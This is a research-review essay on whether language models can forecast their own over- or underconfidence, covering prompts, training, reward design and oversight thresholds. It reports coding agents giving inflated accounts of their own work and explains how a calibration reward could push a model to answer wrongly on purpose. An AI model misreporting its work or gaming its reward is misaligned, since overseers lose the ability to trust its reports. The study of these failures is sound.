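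The identical medians suggest that the three agents' forecasts reflected a shared estimate of how long such tasks take and little information about each agent's own speed, though each did forecast longer times for longer tasks. Much of that estimate may come from surface cues such as how complex a task looks. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (a 2026 study of models' estimates of their own running time) tested models on pairs of tasks in which apparent complexity was misleading, and they picked the slower task no more often than chance. Forecasting how long a task will take is also a different skill from working for a set time. GPT-6 Astra's forecasts missed by a typical factor of 2.9, but when Ofengenden and Andriushchenko told it how long to work, it missed by a factor of only 1.18. In 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, it waited idle after apparently finishing the work.

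After the work, the agents could estimate quite accurately how long it had taken if they could see the record. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by 7%. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the timestamps, other time cues and the model's hidden reasoning, its estimates were off by a factor of more than five. Its accuracy had come largely from the record, and another model could have read the same timestamps.

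## Experiments that tell a model about its record or bias

A record of graded answers might help a model decide how far to trust its own confidence, just as timestamps helped an agent estimate its working time. Even a model that cannot forecast its bias might correct it once told the direction. Researchers have given models information ranging from a passing remark about difficulty to a full set of scores by domain.

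### Warnings and known odds

The simplest intervention is a warning such as "you tend to be overconfident". The prompt in the contract game included something similar, describing a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence, but every model continued to overestimate its chances of success.

Remarks about difficulty seem to have little effect. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tests what language models know about their own abilities. In one of its eight experiments, some questions came with a remark that they were extremely hard and others with a remark that they were trivially easy. Wang scored several signs of confidence from 0 to 1, including how much a model bet on its answer and how much it hedged. On average, the "hard" remark changed these scores by 0.037 and the "easy" remark by 0.018. These are absolute changes, so confidence may sometimes have moved the wrong way. Models that respond so little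 to a misleading remark may respond as little to a true one. Some small models were easier to sway. Llama 3.1 8B's bets changed by about 0.41 when the prompt appealed to the authority of experts.

Models respond much more to a number. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold three-round policy debates. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two chances should add up to 100% and average 50%. The bias can therefore be measured without a judge deciding who won.

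| Debate | Confidence after the opening speech | Confidence after the final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 73% | 83% |
| Against a copy of itself, described as equally capable | 64% | 75% |
| Against a copy of itself, with the chance of winning given as exactly 50% | 50% | 57% |

Describing the opponent as equally capable already implied even odds, but the models' confidence did not reflect this. When the prompt stated the odds explicitly, average confidence after the opening speech was exactly 50%. This is a weak form of self-correction, since the models only had to repeat a number from the prompt, and their confidence still rose gradually during the debate.

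The average of 50% also hides errors in both directions. GPT-4o mini averaged 57% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. Gemini 2.0 Flash had averaged 43% against its copy before it was told the odds, so a warning about overconfidence would have been false for it. Telling it the correct odds did not raise its average to 50%. The drop from 43% to 36% could be chance, because each figure comes from only 12 widely scattered bets. Across the ten models, the average size of the bias fell from 15 points to 4.

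A false warning could do more harm on easy questions. Suppose a warning made every model that Michael and colleagues tested lower its confidence by 9 points, the size of the models' overall overconfidence. The average bias would fall from +25 to +16 on the law school puzzles and from +10 to +1 on the true-or-false questions. But it would go from −5 to −14 on school science and from −12 to −21 on the college admission reading questions. The average size of the bias over the six sets would fall only from about 13 points to 10. A warning that applied only to the hard sets would work better, but its writer would need to know which sets were hard.

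Criticism can also push a model's confidence too low. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered two-choice questions about latitude and then saw advice from another model whose accuracy was stated, so the researchers could calculate how far an ideal reasoner would change its confidence. The models trusted their first choices too much and lost too much confidence when criticized. A model might treat a warning about its calibration as criticism, but the experiment did not test that.

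### Records of past results

A record can show the size of an error as well as its direction. In 2025, Fang, Zhao and Cheng tried to improve a model's calibration by adding a summary of its past successes and failures to the prompt, according to Barkan and colleagues. The contract game also kept a record in the prompt, with mixed results.

Another method looks up only the relevant part of the record. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) retrieves graded past episodes and uses them to estimate the probability that the current solution is correct, without further training. Xiao and colleagues also found that graded examples in the prompt help a model predict which answers are correct. The benefit probably comes from the examples rather than self-knowledge, since the models in their tests generally had no advantage over outsiders. An ordinary statistical correction can use the same graded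 answers, so a record in the prompt is worth including only if it works better than that correction.

Wang found almost no learning from feedback. Each model received feedback on questions in one domain, then bet on further questions from that domain and from an unrelated one. If the feedback had taught it something about the domain, its bets should have differed between the two. For 10 of the 15 models, the average difference was below 0.03. For three of them it was zero to four decimal places, as it would be for a model that always bets the same amount. However, Wang compared only bets placed after the feedback, so a model that reacted by becoming more cautious about everything would also have shown no difference.

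The tone of a prompt may matter more than the facts in it. In another of Wang's experiments, the scores most models gave changed more when the prompt conveyed an evaluator's approval or disapproval than when it varied the difficulty in neutral terms. A model that lowers its confidence after a warning may therefore be responding to the disapproval, and if so, it would also lower its confidence when the warning was wrong.

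### Scores by domain

Wang's largest experiment gave models their own results by domain. Wang first measured each model's accuracy in eight domains, such as arithmetic, factual knowledge and social reasoning, and counted a domain as weak if the model scored below its median there. Each of the 597 tasks that followed had two parts from different domains. For each part, a model could answer alone, use a tool or pass the work on. Wang counted a "confident failure" whenever a model answered a part from a weak domain alone and got it wrong.

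Sixteen models did the tasks under four conditions. In the first, they had no information about themselves. In the second, they saw their own scores, and in the third, they also got instructions on how to act on those scores. In the fourth, an outside program used the scores to decide which parts the model could do alone. The table's columns on unaided work cover 11 of the models and all domains, and the last column is calculated from Wang's published totals.

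| Condition | Confident failures in weak domains | Share of parts done alone | Share right when done alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.600 | 89.8% | 36.1% |
| Own scores | 0.605 | 84.7% | 36.6% |
| Scores and instructions | 0.514 | 76.5% | 37.6% |
| Outside rule | 0.143 | 45.7% | 46.0% |

The scores alone did not measurably change the failure rate in weak domains. Instructions lowered it by 9 points, and taking the decision away from the model lowered it by another 37. Wang concludes that the models have some knowledge of their strengths and weaknesses but do not act on it.

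The totals suggest, though, that the 11 models gave up roughly the right kind of work, but far too little of it. They gave up about 5% more of the parts when they saw their scores, and about 13% more with instructions. If their other answers stayed the same, they had been right on only about 27% of the parts they gave up, compared with 36% overall. The parts that the outside rule took away had nearly the same success rate, 26%. These totals don't fully fit with the unchanged failure rate in weak domains when models had only their scores, perhaps because that rate covers five more models.

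Part of the outside rule's success also follows from how the failure rate is defined. The rate counts only unaided answers in weak domains, so a rule that hands all such work to helpers brings it to zero. Yet the model would have got 39% of the parts that the rule handed over right by itself. A more useful measure is how many parts end up with a right answer, which depends on who takes over. With helpers who were right only half the time, the rule still raised the overall success rate from 37% to 47%.

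The experiment measures the models' choices, not whether they revised their confidence. A model might have lowered its stated probability from 80% to 60% after seeing its scores and still answered alone. The models also may not have learned whether they were overconfident or underconfident. Wang's main measure of self-knowledge, the "MIRROR gap", takes the absolute difference in each domain between a model's accuracy when it bets on its answers and its accuracy when it answers freely, then averages these differences over the eight domains. Wang interprets the positive gaps as overconfidence, but an average of absolute differences cannot be negative, and neither accuracy measures confidence. Every model got more answers right when it bet. Llama 3.3 70B got 77% right with a bet and 50% without.

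The study has several other weaknesses. Wang worked alone and independently, and the only proprietary frontier model among the 16 was the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Failed requests to the models left 28% of the records in the main experiment missing. If every missing record counts as a wrong answer, the outside rule reduces confident failures by 56% instead of 73%. The reference list also gives the wrong authors and title for the study by Barkan and colleagues. The finding that scores alone bring no benefit therefore needs independent replication, preferably with current models and with probabilities stated before and after the models see their scores. A control group that received false scores would show whether models follow whatever numbers they see. Wang's data format has a field for such a control, but the main results do not include one.

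Scores by domain are also hard to apply when a task draws on several skills at once. In a separate test, Wang asked 16 models, without giving them their scores, how confident they were of completing 112 tasks that each combined two domains, covering all 28 possible pairs. Every model averaged more than 73% confidence and less than 54% accuracy, so each was overconfident by at least 19 points. They may not have accounted for having to get both halves right. If a model succeeds at each of two skills 70% of the time, and the successes are independent, it will succeed at both only 49% of the time.

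### Rating an answer as someone else's

Changing a prompt can lower a model's confidence even when the prompt doesn't mention bias. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of labeled messages, some from the user and some from the model. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense placed the same answer in either the model's message or the user's, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested six open models on the MMLU exam questions and ran a smaller check on GPT-5.2. The table shows how many points more confident the models were in an answer when it appeared as their own.

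| How the researchers measured confidence | Average of six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the model assigns to the word "true" | 16 | 8 |
| Percentage stated by the model | 18 | 11 |
| Choice of seven levels from "very low" to "very high" | 27 | 22 |

The size of the effect depended heavily on the model. When asked for a percentage, Qwen3 30B gave its own answers 35 points more confidence than the user's, while Llama 3.1 70B gave its own less than 2 points more. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems, on questions about common misconceptions and on exam questions without listed options, with averages between 8 and 20 points.

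Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model trusts its own process of producing answers, since it would otherwise have answered differently. In the main test, however, the models had not produced the answers. The researchers put each of the four options into the model's message in turn, so three quarters of the answers attributed to it were wrong. Placing an answer in the model's message was enough to raise the model's confidence in it.

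They recommend showing a model its answer as if the user had written it. This lowered the expected calibration error in all their comparisons, by up to 26 points on average for one way of asking. The models were still overconfident, since their confidences in the four options added up to well over 100%. The method lowered confidence in right answers as well as wrong ones, so it works mostly as a general reduction in confidence. The main test favors such a reduction because only one of the four options is correct, so an average confidence above 25% is too high.

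None of these comparisons shows an overcorrection, but the method could cause one in a model that is already underconfident. For example, DeepSeek Flash was underconfident by 13 points when Meyer and colleagues asked it to rate its finished trivia answers. Lowering its confidence by 10 points would have left it underconfident by 23. Someone therefore has to know the direction of the bias before choosing the prompt.

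It's unclear how far a model's preference for its own output explains overconfidence in longer work. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that it does not explain the overconfidence of coding agents. Telling the agents to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but that instruction changes what the model examines, while moving an answer to the user's message changes only the answer's apparent source.

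### Hedging in event forecasts

Forecasting systems have shown the opposite bias. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that estimates the probability of events such as election results and price changes. Several agents search the news and make separate forecasts, and a supervising agent looks into their disagreements. The underlying model, OpenAI's o3, tended to hedge its forecasts toward 50%, so it might give 60% to an event whose true probability was 85%.

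Hedging of this kind does not show up in the average forecast. Suppose a system gives 60% to events that happen 85% of the time and 40% to an equal number of events that happen 15% of the time. Its average forecast is 50%, and half the events happen. The bias shows up in the system's confidence in the outcome it considers more likely, which is 60% in both cases. That outcome occurs 85% of the time, so the system is underconfident by 25 points.

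An example in *AIA Forecaster* shows the model hedging in its reasoning. Asked whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive, o3 calculated a chance above 99% that it would survive any given week, then mentioned unlikely ways it might fall and lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge". Another example is less convincing. The model gave a 60% chance that a bond index would rise, and the index had historically risen in 61% of months. It did rise, but one outcome doesn't show that 60% was too low.

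Alur and colleagues found simple changes to the prompt "largely ineffective" against hedging, although they give no figures. They used a mathematical correction instead. Platt scaling, in the form they chose, moves each probability $p$ away from one half:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p^{a}}{p^{a} + (1-p)^{a}}, \qquad a = \sqrt{3} \approx 1.73.$$

The correction raises a forecast of 60% to 67% and one of 85% to 95%, and leaves one of 50% unchanged. If events forecast at 60% happened 85% of the time, the correction would remove just over a quarter of the gap. When a forecast is on the wrong side of 50%, the correction makes it worse, for example by lowering 40% to 33% for an event that then happens.

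Alur and colleagues took the value of $a$ from earlier work on combining forecasts instead of fitting it to their own results, to avoid tailoring the system to the test. They also tried fitted values on the same 498 questions. Lower Brier scores are better.

| Correction to the average of the agents' forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Fixed value of $a$ | 0.1076 |
| Value fitted to the other questions in the set | 0.1071 |
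| Value fitted to a different set of questions | 0.1104 |

The correction worked, but a value fitted to a different set of questions gave only a little over half as much improvement as the fixed value. With hindsight, the best value for the full system was 2.27, so the fixed value probably left some of the hedging in place.

Part of the excess caution that the adjustment corrected may have come from combining forecasts rather than from the model. Each forecaster may lack information that others have, so a middle value of their forecasts can be more cautious than their combined evidence justifies. This also happens with people. The best value of $a$ was 1.72 for a group of superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The AI system's best value was higher, which suggests that it hedged more than this group.

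*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correction, with the same value of $a$, to a later forecaster, GPT-5.1. On 1,587 newer questions, the Brier score worsened from 0.152 to 0.154. A small adjustment that pulled each forecast toward the average for a group of related questions improved the score by 0.9%. Both changes are small, and Yuan and colleagues did not test why the correction didn't help. GPT-5.1 may hedge less than o3, or it may have been on the wrong side of 50% more often. Either way, a correction that suits one forecasting system can be wrong for another, even when the first system's bias had a clear direction.

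Yuan and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 evidence that some of its forecasts had to be wrong. A candidate's chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote, for example, cannot be lower than the chance of winning by at least 5%, but separate forecasts often break such rules. The researchers showed the model groups of related questions with its first forecasts and the rules, then asked it to revise the forecasts. The revisions removed every contradiction but made its Brier score 4.0% worse. When the prompt instead included the reasoning and evidence behind each forecast, the score improved by 5.8%, although most contradictions remained.

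## Training a model to predict its own accuracy, and what it learns

Unlike putting a model's scores in the prompt, training changes the model itself. A developer can collect thousands of the model's answers, grade them, and adjust the model's weights until its confidence fits the grades. This removes most of the average bias on the kinds of questions used in training, but in a new domain the model can again be overconfident or underconfident.

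### Why training removes the average bias

Training works by minimizing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from its target. For confidence, a natural choice is the squared error $(c-y)^2$ from the Brier score, with $y$ again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, its expected loss is

$$E\bigl[(c-y)^2\bigr] = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

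which is lowest when $c = p$. A loss that rewards stating the true probability in this way is called a proper scoring rule. Not every plausible loss has this property. With the absolute error $|c-y|$ and a 65% chance of being right, the expected loss is $0.65(1-c) + 0.35c = 0.65 - 0.30c$, which is lowest at $c = 1$. Training on the absolute error would therefore teach the model to be overconfident by 35 points.

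Training on squared error also removes the average bias. If a model's confidence is 0.15 too high on average, lowering every confidence by 0.15 would reduce its loss by $0.15^2 = 0.0225$. Once training has reached the lowest possible loss, no such improvement is left, so the average bias is zero. The same holds within contract law and within chemistry if the model can tell the two subjects apart. Otherwise, training may leave it overconfident in one and underconfident in the other.

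All this applies to the training questions and to new questions of the same kind. The loss doesn't measure performance in other domains, so how well the model predicts its accuracy there depends on which clues it learned to use.

### Accuracy near the training data, consistency farther away

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied those clues in ten small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. The researchers measured a model's accuracy on each question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They trained each model to predict that number from the question alone. To do this, they added a small set of new weights and a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal activity into a number between 0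 and 1.

The predictions were tested on topics left out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. Before training, when asked in words for their chance of being right, the models gave answers that were almost unrelated to their accuracy (an average correlation of 0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the rise may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a percentage. The trained version can also no longer answer questions, so it is a separate forecaster built from the original model.

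Correlation and AUROC do not measure bias. Yax and colleagues also chose the left-out topics so that the models were about as accurate on them as on the training topics. In medicine, for example, average accuracy was 55.0% on the training topics and 54.3% on the left-out ones. A forecaster that always gave the training average would therefore have had almost no bias on the left-out topics. This makes the study a better test of what confidence tracks from question to question than of whether average confidence is right in a new domain.

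One thing it might follow is consistency, or how far the model concentrates on one answer. With $M$ options that receive probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, Yax and colleagues define it as

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{-\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j}{\log M}.$$

Consistency is 0 if all the options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one, right or wrong. In medicine, the trained confidence of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. In arithmetic, the correlation was stronger with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

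The difference seems to depend on how similar the test questions are to the training questions. The left-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training set contained harder multiplication along with easy addition and subtraction. It contained nothing as close to ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic faced questions on medicine or science, their confidence also followed consistency. Among individual questions, too, the farther a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy.

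The models learned to follow consistency early in training. On science and medicine, they later also learned how accurate they were on individual training questions, but this did not carry over to new topics. Yax and colleagues compare this second clue to what an outside observer could learn by watching the model's results, while the model can read consistency from its own state on any question.

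### A question answered wrongly every time

Consistency helps predict accuracy as long as consistent answers are usually right. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the most probable option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it is not. A forecaster that sees only the consistency must give the same confidence in both cases.

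Suppose the favorite is correct on 80% of such questions in the training domain. The forecaster minimizes squared error by stating the average accuracy, $0.8 \times 0.97 + 0.2 \times 0.01 \approx 0.78$. It is then underconfident by 0.19 on each question the model gets right and overconfident by 0.77 on each question the model gets wrong. These errors cancel on average because the model gets four times as many questions right as wrong, but they may not cancel in a new domain, where that ratio can differ.

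| Domain | Favorite option correct | Accuracy | Confidence | Signed bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 80% | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |
| New domain with more firm mistakes | 50% | 0.49 | 0.78 | +0.29 |
| New domain with fewer firm mistakes | 95% | 0.92 | 0.78 | −0.14 |

When the model almost always gets a question wrong, its confidence can only be too high, because its accuracy is already near zero. On medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence was close to its accuracy for questions it reliably got right, slightly too low for those in between, and far too high for many it reliably got wrong. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the chance of guessing correctly, so it was at least 24 points too high on a question with 1% accuracy.

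Asking the question again would not reveal such an error, because the model would give the same wrong answer. Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect these errors itself, since it can hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. To forecast the direction of its bias in a new domain, the trained model would need information on whether its firm answers there are right more or less often than in the training domains, and the consistency of its answers doesn't provide that.

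### Transfer to new domains

In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) deliberately based the training targets on how consistently a model answered. They asked two larger models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, each question ten times, counted how often the most common answer appeared, and then measured how often answers with that count were right. If answers that appeared eight times out of ten were right only 35% of the time, the model learned to state a confidence of about 0.35 for them. Training used the usual loss for predicting text, so the correction came from the targets instead of a squared error.

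The training questions came from three sets: academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. The table gives results for GPT-4.1-mini, with the ECE in points.

| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy after training | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 21% | 75 | 4 |
| Trivia | Mathematics | 6% | 75 | 38 |
| Academic | Trivia | 49% | 41 | 4 |
| All three | Law | 62% | 33 | 20 |
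| All three | Medicine | 68% | 23 | 18 |
| All three | Common misconceptions | 78% | 10 | 18 |

The starting errors in mathematics and trivia look worse than they would in ordinary use because Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed, which left mostly hard ones. GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on 46% of the full mathematics set but only 23% of the test questions.

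Both models were overconfident in the training domains before training. The tables don't give the direction of the error after training, but in some cases it can be worked out from the numbers. The underconfident part of the ECE can't exceed the share of right answers, because confidence can't fall below zero. After training on trivia, GPT-4.1-mini got only 6% of the mathematics questions right, so at most 6 of the 38 points of ECE can be underconfidence. At least 32 must be overconfidence, which makes the signed bias at least +26. Some of this overconfidence arose because the training also made the model worse at mathematics.

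On questions about common misconceptions, the models were probably underconfident instead. The version of Llama with the broadest training answered 84% of these questions correctly and had an ECE of 18 points. If all of that error were overconfidence, its average confidence would be 102%, so at least part of it was underconfidence. The models had learned to state low confidence because most answers in the training sets were wrong, but they usually answered these questions correctly. ECE on this set rose after training for both models, although the published tables do not mark the rise as statistically significant.

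Training improved discrimination in most of the new domains, so it did more than lower every confidence by the same amount. In medicine, for example, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.75. But the general level of confidence reflected the difficulty of the training questions, so the model tended to be overconfident on harder questions than those and underconfident on easier ones. Someone who knew how hard the training and new questions were could have guessed the direction of the miscalibration without asking the model.

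Xiao and colleagues also found that discrimination carried over to a new domain better than calibration did. They trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models to general exam questions, then had it predict which trivia answers were right. Its AUROC was about the same as that of a predictor trained on trivia (0.896 versus 0.895), but its ECE was higher (0.105 versus 0.023). Recalibrating it on 5% of the trivia data lowered the ECE to 0.031. The model had already learned which answers to trust more, so it needed only a few graded trivia answers to correct its overall level of confidence.

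### Transfer to other questions about confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested whether training a model to state well-calibrated confidence in single answers also improves its ability to judge which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. Training on either task alone did not reliably improve the other. They conclude that the models learned two distinct routines. Training on both tasks together gave better single-answer confidence in new domains than training on that task alone, at least for discrimination. For comparisons, it helped GPT-4.1-mini but not Llama.

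A second-order forecast is a further step from either task. If training on single questions does not even improve comparisons between two questions, there is little reason to expect it to teach a model that it is overconfident in contract law, for example. The training could even make such a forecast worse. A model that correctly predicted its own overconfidence might keep predicting it after training has removed the bias, because the training did not correct the prediction.

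A developer could train the forecast directly. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a general method for training models to be consistent across related prompts, and they include cases of models describing their own behavior. Calibration is one such case, since a model's stated confidence describes how accurate its answers are, which can be checked by grading them. Their method could also cover a question such as "Will your confidence in contract law run too high?", by comparing the model's reply with the bias measured over many answers. The developer would have to keep the model's ordinary confidences fixed while training the forecast, so that the forecast still applied to them.

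### Rewarding calibration in reinforcement learning

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and receives a reward that depends on the result. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it does not depend on the stated confidence at all. A simple remedy is to subtract the squared error from it:

$$\text{reward} = y - (c-y)^2.$$

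For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence is again $c = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p - p(1-p) = p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The choice of scoring rule matters more here than in ordinary training, because the model also chooses its answer. The logarithmic score is another proper scoring rule: it adds $\log c$ to the reward if the answer is right and $\log(1-c)$ if it is wrong. For a model whose best answer has a 30% chance of being right, honest confidence gives an expected reward of $0.30 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.7\log 0.7 \approx -0.31$. If the model instead gives an answer it knows is wrong, with a confidence of zero, its reward is 0. The combined reward would therefore encourage deliberate mistakes on hard questions. With the squared error, the expected reward is 0.09 for the honest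 attempt and 0 for the deliberate mistake.

Pres and colleagues cite Damani and colleagues among those who train models to describe their own uncertainty. The squared penalty in a calibration reward treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. Like any other training on graded answers, the reward removes the average bias only for the mix of questions that the model practiced on. Reinforcement learning also changes how often the model is right, so the model has to keep adjusting its confidence during training.

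### Whether the prediction is self-knowledge

A trained model might predict its accuracy by examining its own state, or it might have learned from the training record which questions it tends to get wrong. Binder and colleagues introduced the usual test for such privileged access in 2024. They trained two models on the same record of the first model's behavior, then compared how well each predicted what the first model would do.

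Xiao and colleagues ran this test with Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on general exam questions. When the predictors saw the answers, Qwen was better at judging both its own answers and Llama's, probably because it knew more about the subjects. To remove that advantage, they had the models predict from the question alone. Llama was then correct about its own success on 77.6% of questions, and Qwen did about equally well, at 78.2%.

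These two scores are weaker evidence than they appear because Llama answers about 78% of such questions correctly, so a program that always predicted success would have scored about the same. A measure of discrimination would compare the predictors better. But Xiao and colleagues found a similar pattern with other models and without training. Their predictor trained on eight models' records also beat predictors trained on one model's record by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. It even predicted the correctness of Qwen3-8B, the model it was built from, better than a copy trained only on Qwen3-8B's own record.

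Tests on other kinds of behavior have had mixed results. Binder and colleagues found that models trained on their own behavior predicted their own choices in hypothetical situations better than other models did, although the advantage was often limited to simple settings. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no such advantage in two small models trained to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their replies. Blandfort and Pawar gave models their measured history instead of training them. The models' predictions of their own behavior correlated at 0.19 with the results, while predictions by an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, correlated at 0.28 using the same history.

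*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers evidence for privileged access. It found that a model's explanation of its own behavior helped predict what it would do in other cases, and helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. Reasoning models may have had an advantage because they had access to their own reasoning, but the result also held for Gemma 3 models, which do not reason before answering. The study concerns behavior in general, so it doesn't show that a model can predict how often it is right.

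In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why it is hard to find privileged knowledge of correctness, meaning information a model has about its own accuracy that other models lack. They trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using the internal activity of either that model or another one as it read the question. Over all questions, a model's own activity generally predicted its correctness no better than another model's did. But the three models they compared were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions. On those questions, a signal that predicts one model's success also predicts another's.

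They therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, a model's own internal activity now predicted its success about 5% better than the other model's activity did, in all nine combinations of model and question set. In mathematics there was still no advantage. The factual advantage grew from the early layers of the network to the later ones, which would fit a memory search for facts. The models were small, and a classifier trained on internal activity may detect information that the model cannot state.

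### What a shared sense of difficulty can forecast

Questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong make up a small part of most tests, but they can determine whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Suppose another model gets 72% of the questions in a domain right, and the model under study states an average confidence of 72%. On 20% of the questions, exactly one of the two models is right. If the model under study is right on 14 of those 20 percentage points, its accuracy is 80% and it is underconfident by 8 points. If it is right on only 6 of them, its accuracy is 64% and it is overconfident by 8 points. The model cannot tell these cases apart using only a sense of difficulty that both models share.

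More generally, let $s$ be the average accuracy of other models in a domain, $u$ the amount by which this model's accuracy differs from it, and $\bar{c}$ the model's mean confidence. Then

$$\text{bias} = \bar{c} - (s + u) = (\bar{c} - s) - u.$$

A shared sense of difficulty helps to estimate $s$, and anyone can measure $\bar{c}$ from a sample of the model's replies. The forecast is then $\bar{c} - s$, and its direction is right unless $u$ has the same sign as the forecast and is larger in magnitude. If average confidence is 80% and other models are right 50% of the time, the forecast of overconfidence holds unless this model beats the others by at least 30 points. If other models are right 75% of the time, an advantage of 6 points reverses the direction.

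Shared difficulty can therefore reveal large biases, including the hard-easy effect in models whose confidence hardly changes with difficulty, but it becomes less useful as training improves. If a model has learned to match its confidence to the shared difficulty, $\bar{c}$ equals $s$ in every domain and the remaining bias is $-u$. Forecasting that bias would require knowledge of what is particular to this model, because training has already removed the part that an outsider could have forecast from difficulty.

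Part of $u$ depends on settings that the model may have no information about. Xiao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B got 60% of college chemistry questions right without reasoning and 76% with it. A confidence of 70% would therefore be 10 points too high without reasoning and 6 points too low with it. Compressing Llama 3.1 8B to use less memory barely changed its overall accuracy, but on 20% of questions its answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In college mathematics, its accuracy fell from 45% to 36%.

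### Confidence as readiness to commit

The other component of the bias is the stated confidence, which may not be an estimate of accuracy at all. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked eight models with no special training in calibration to answer questions and state their confidence. Kumaran told each model only afterwards that it could either commit to its answer, which would go to a fictitious user, or withdraw it and say "I don't know".

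Stated confidence predicted whether a model would later withdraw its answer much better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The AUROC was 0.16 higher on average, and the difference was about as large in reasoning models as in others. Confidence was still related to correctness, and the models withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones.

This gap could have a trivial cause. If a model withdraws every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict the decision almost perfectly, no matter how well it tracks the truth. For the four models that do not reason before answering, Kumaran therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. The part of stated confidence that this probability could not explain still predicted whether the model would commit, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than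 chance, with a median of 0.49.

The decision to withdraw an answer also seems to form early. A simple classifier, given Gemma 4's internal activity just after the model answered and before any mention of withdrawing, predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94. It predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. When Kumaran shifted the activity in a direction associated with low stated confidence, the model withdrew more answers.

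These results don't establish the direction of the models' bias. But if confidence partly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer, the bias can change while accuracy stays the same, and a model forecasting its bias would have to predict both its readiness to commit and its accuracy. Training that makes a model more willing to answer, for example, could raise its confidence in every domain without teaching it anything new. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward confidence for its role in regulating style and caution without tying it closely to correctness, although the experiments did not test this.

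## What overseers can rely on

Overseers usually cannot check everything an AI system produces. They can accept answers whose stated confidence is above a threshold and send the rest to a reviewer. Overseers of coding agents must also decide how much weight to give an agent's report on its own work. These reports can be far too favorable. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, agents that reviewed finished code overestimated its average chance of success by 34 to 55 points.

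Which answers pass a confidence threshold also depends on how the overseer asks for confidence. Meyer and colleagues had two models rate their finished trivia answers, then asked about the same answers in different words or asked for the chance that each was wrong. The new wording alone moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 0.80. An overseer should therefore settle the prompt first, because a bias measured with one prompt may not apply to another.

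### What a forecast is worth at a threshold

Suppose a model gives 400 answers and states a confidence of 0.90 in each. A reviewer needs five minutes per answer and catches every error, while an error that gets through takes 40 minutes to repair. Reviewing an answer saves time on average when its chance of being wrong is above 5/40, or 12.5%, so the overseer accepts any answer with a confidence above 0.875 without review. The overseer therefore accepts all 400 answers and expects 40 errors.

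| Share right | Signed bias | Errors | Hours of repair if all are accepted | Hours to review all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 40 | 26.7 | 33.3 |
| 80% | +0.10 | 80 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| 98% | −0.08 | 8 | 5.3 | 33.3 |

If the model is overconfident by 0.10, the batch of 400 answers contains 80 errors instead of 40. If the model correctly forecasts this, the overseer reviews the batch and saves 20 hours. But if the model forecasts overconfidence when 98% of its answers are right, the overseer reviews all 400 to catch 8 errors and loses 28 hours. If these are the only two possibilities, following the warning saves time on average only when the warning is right more than 58% of the time, since 28/(20 + 28) is about 0.58.

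A forecast that correctly warns of the direction of the bias is useful here only if the bias is larger than 0.025. With a bias of +0.01, there are 44 errors, which take 29 hours to repair, so reviewing everything would still be a waste of time.

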